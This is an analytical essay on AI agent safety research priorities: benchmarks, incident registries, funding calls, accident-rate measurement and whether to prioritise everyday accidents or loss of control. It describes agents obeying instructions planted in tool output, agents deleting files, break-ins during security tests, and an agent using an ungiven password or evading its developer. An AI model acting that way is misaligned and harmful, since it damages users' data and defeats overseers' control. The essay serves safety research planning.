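Researchers have built many tests of whether agents resist attacks. InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark, pairs each of 17 tools with each of 62 attacks, for 1,054 cases. In each case, a tool returns text in which an attacker has planted an instruction.

Kumar and colleagues compared InjecAgent with their incident registry, which distinguishes twelve "surfaces", or parts of a system that an incident can involve. InjecAgent covers three of them: enterprise assistants and browser agents, with 434 cases each, and coding agents, with 186. It has no cases for the other nine, which include multi-agent systems and agents' stored memory. The registry also contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, whereas every InjecAgent case involves one.

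InjecAgent tests attacks, as intended, but a developer might treat a good score as evidence that an agent is safe in ordinary use. To cover accidents, researchers would have to vary the workload, system state, permissions and means of recovery, without any text from an attacker. They could borrow InjecAgent's method and combine 17 ordinary tasks with 62 hazards, such as a missing backup or a folder of pointers. ROGUE-AI's replications already provide some of these hazards.

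There are also good reasons to keep studying attacks. The registry lists 110 real-world attacks or attempts, 92 of which did harm, and 87 harmful failures without an attacker. Attackers also look for ways around new defences, whereas pointers don't change when a developer makes an agent stop following them. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts depend on what people publish and so can't determine priorities. Some research helps with both attacks and accidents, because narrow permissions and separate backups limit the damage whoever causes it.

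### From single agents to populations

Most safety evaluations test models in isolation, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Such tests can miss what happens when agents work together, as the sepsis experiment in *Aligning AI Teams* showed.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners offered up to $10 million for research on large groups of agents. The partners include Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and ARIA, a British government research agency. The funders want realistic test environments such as virtual marketplaces, studies of how networks of agents fail, stronger systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor agents after release. Grants go up to $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

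This work may be less urgent for a reason given in the call itself, which is that most groups of agents today work for a single organisation that can reorganise them if they fail. The accidents at Replit and PocketOS each involved only one agent. But waiting also has drawbacks, because researchers need time to build test environments, and companies may be reluctant to change how their agents communicate once many other firms depend on it.

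The funders also ask applicants to show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. Failures that involve several companies' agents meet this test well, because no single company can see or fix the whole system.

The call mainly concerns agents that interact, not separate agents that fail together after a faulty update. Researchers could study these joint failures using developers' records of past updates, which would show how often faults reached many users and how long they went unnoticed. This would probably cost less than simulating a marketplace, but developers would have to share the records.

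### From the model to the whole system

A model's test results depend partly on its harness, the software around it. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that another could have given quite different results. Permissions and backups also greatly affected severity in the database experiment.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reflects this wider view. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, starting with least privilege. Others include keeping auditable records and letting people interrupt an agent. The report concludes that no single actor can make agents reliable and secure, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects.

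It is less clear that this work needs more research. Least privilege is an old principle, and Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They argue that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Persuading companies to store their backups separately might therefore prevent more accidents than another research project.

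But existing methods leave open how to limit an agent's access to what its task requires. An administrator can work out what access a payroll program needs because its job stays the same. Software for agents would have to work out the minimum access for a task that a user typed a moment ago, without blocking the task or asking so many questions that the user stops reading them. Researchers also need to find out which irreversible actions an agent could delay without becoming useless. Holding every email for an hour would prevent some accidents, but few people would want an assistant that did this.

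### From anecdotes to accident rates

We can't calculate an accident rate from the incident collections, and Trout and colleagues' proposed database of near misses would not change this. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA says reports to its voluntary aviation system can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen or whether they are becoming more common. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how much agents are used, which mostly only developers can measure.

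Researchers could start by measuring small accidents. In the running example, users restore a file after one task in 1,000. A random sample of 100,000 tasks would contain about 100 restorations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. With larger samples, researchers could compare versions of the agent, groups of users and levels of permission. Serious losses are too rare to measure by sampling, so the developer would have to count them across all its users. Researchers would then need to check whether the conditions that lead to many restorations also lead to serious losses.

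A company can fix a known hazard without knowing how often it causes accidents. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by programs after one well-publicised accident. Measuring accident rates also requires examining records of people's private work, and a developer that has to publish its rate has a reason to define accidents narrowly. Rates are more useful for deciding whether to release an agent more widely or whether an expensive safeguard is justified. For those decisions, even a rough rate from an independent researcher would be better than a long list of incidents.

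### What experts and funders rank highly

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It combined existing research agendas into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment.

For a numerical ranking, the best source is O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*. They asked experts to rate 105 technical research areas from 1 to 5 on two questions. One was whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (importance). The other was whether an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant progress (tractability). They then multiplied the two average ratings. These are some of the results:

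| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
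| Measuring and testing multi-agent systems | 7 | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| Access control and interface hardening | Outside top 15 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

The ranking supports more work on monitoring and on groups of agents. Access control's low tractability suggests that spending $10 million on it would achieve little, though the survey treats access control as part of securing AI systems in general, not only as limiting agents' permissions.

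The survey can't show how much everyday accidents matter, because it defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. Its results are also fragile, because only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and only three rated the importance of the top area. If one of those three had given it a 4 instead of a 5, the area would have fallen to third place. The survey closed in March 2025, before the Replit accident and before agents were so widely used.

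Newer agendas pay more attention to agents. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, added a fourth broad area, societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. One of the document's seven policy areas is "AI agents in the economy", where priorities include confining agents so that their mistakes don't spread, and developing benchmarks that better predict reliability in real use. But the document doesn't rank the policy areas, so it gives funders little help in choosing between them.

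Two new programmes fund work on attacks or on models, but neither focuses on how often agents have accidents in everyday use. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) seeks a partner to build an arena where anyone can test the security of multi-agent systems, with a prize pool of several million pounds. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on models that anyone can download, and its suggested topics include measuring and forecasting risk.

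### Should everyday accidents or catastrophes come first?

Some researchers think scarce safety funding should go to preventing loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the likelihood of such an outcome as uncertain, but notes that the harm could be extreme.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the clearest argument for treating mistakes as a lower priority. It defines a mistake as harm that an AI system causes without knowing that it will. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. Nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards in such cases, so Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to work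 about as well as it does for human mistakes. They also expect more capable models, automatic checks on actions and staged deployment to help. They argue that mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, though they don't claim that small accidents will disappear. Severe harm needs earlier research, in their view, because society can't wait for it to happen before deciding how to prevent it.

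Another argument is that companies already have commercial reasons to prevent small accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones, because many AI companies probably worry more about falling behind competitors than about rare liabilities. But markets don't always reward safety. According to Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast aviation and self-driving cars, where it is clear who caused the harm and who is liable, with social media, where it isn't. Lost files on a user's own computer are more like the aviation and car cases, while harm to third parties is often more like the social media case.

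The opposing view is that everyday accidents provide the data and methods for preventing larger ones. The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests support this, since they were unintended, did limited harm and led the company to raise its estimate of catastrophic risk. Some methods also carry over. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) studies loss of control with the same kind of hazard analysis that suits the office agent. But it cites researchers who think classic methods based on failure probabilities can't be used for loss of control, so accident rates may be less useful there than accident analysis.

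The two sides also differ on how advanced AI is likely to fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions and coding tasks many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

An agent's error can be divided into bias, which stays the same from run to run, as when it always deletes the wrong folder, and variance, which changes, as when it makes a different mistake each time. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions, but often less consistent on the hardest ones.

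Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause "industrial accidents" than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This supports research on accidents, but the models they studied included Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, which are far behind today's best. In the ROGUE-AI replays, models usually repeated their harmful choice, which looks more like bias than random error. An agent can also be inconsistent on average and still pursue a harmful goal in the few runs that matter most.

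The choice between the two priorities can depend on the annual chance of loss of control, which nobody knows. Suppose 1,000 products like the office agent do $3.65 billion of damage a year, and companies would prevent 80% of it without publicly funded research, leaving $730 million. Suppose loss of control would do $1 trillion of damage. Its expected damage is $10 billion a year if its annual chance is 1%, and $100 million if the chance is 0.01%. If research could reduce both harms by the same proportion at the same cost, loss of control should come first when its annual chance is above about 0.07%. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" for such scenarios and argues that this justifies continued research, but the finding is far too imprecise to establish whether the chance is above or below 0.07%.

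Other parts of the dispute are easier to test, because the two views predict different things:

| | Customers, liability and better models will fix everyday accidents | Everyday accidents need their own research |
|---|---|---|
| Serious losses | Losses per task fall faster than use grows | Losses per task level off, or fall more slowly than use grows |
| Third parties | Their losses fall about as fast as users' losses | Their losses fall more slowly, because few victims can trace the cause |
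| Insurance | Insurers learn to price agents' accidents and cover them | Exclusions spread, especially for simultaneous failures |
| Larger failures | Records of small accidents give little warning | Small accidents with the same causes come first |

The evidence so far is mixed. Railway's quick change and the fall in rule-breaking among newer models fit the first view, but insurers' growing interest in excluding AI fits the second better. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" AI exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced for several kinds of liability policy. Since January 2026, a standard form has let insurers exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general business policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. But some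 insurers are adding explicit cover for AI, and an exclusion may show only that an insurer can't yet price the risk.

Even if the first view is right about most accidents, companies have the least incentive to prevent accidents that harm third parties or affect many firms at once. Public and charitable money for accident research would therefore do more good if spent on these accidents than on helping developers protect their own customers' files. Some of this research would also help protect against loss of control. For example, a monitoring system that reliably detects when an agent uses a password it was never given would be useful whether the agent was careless or deliberately evading its developer.
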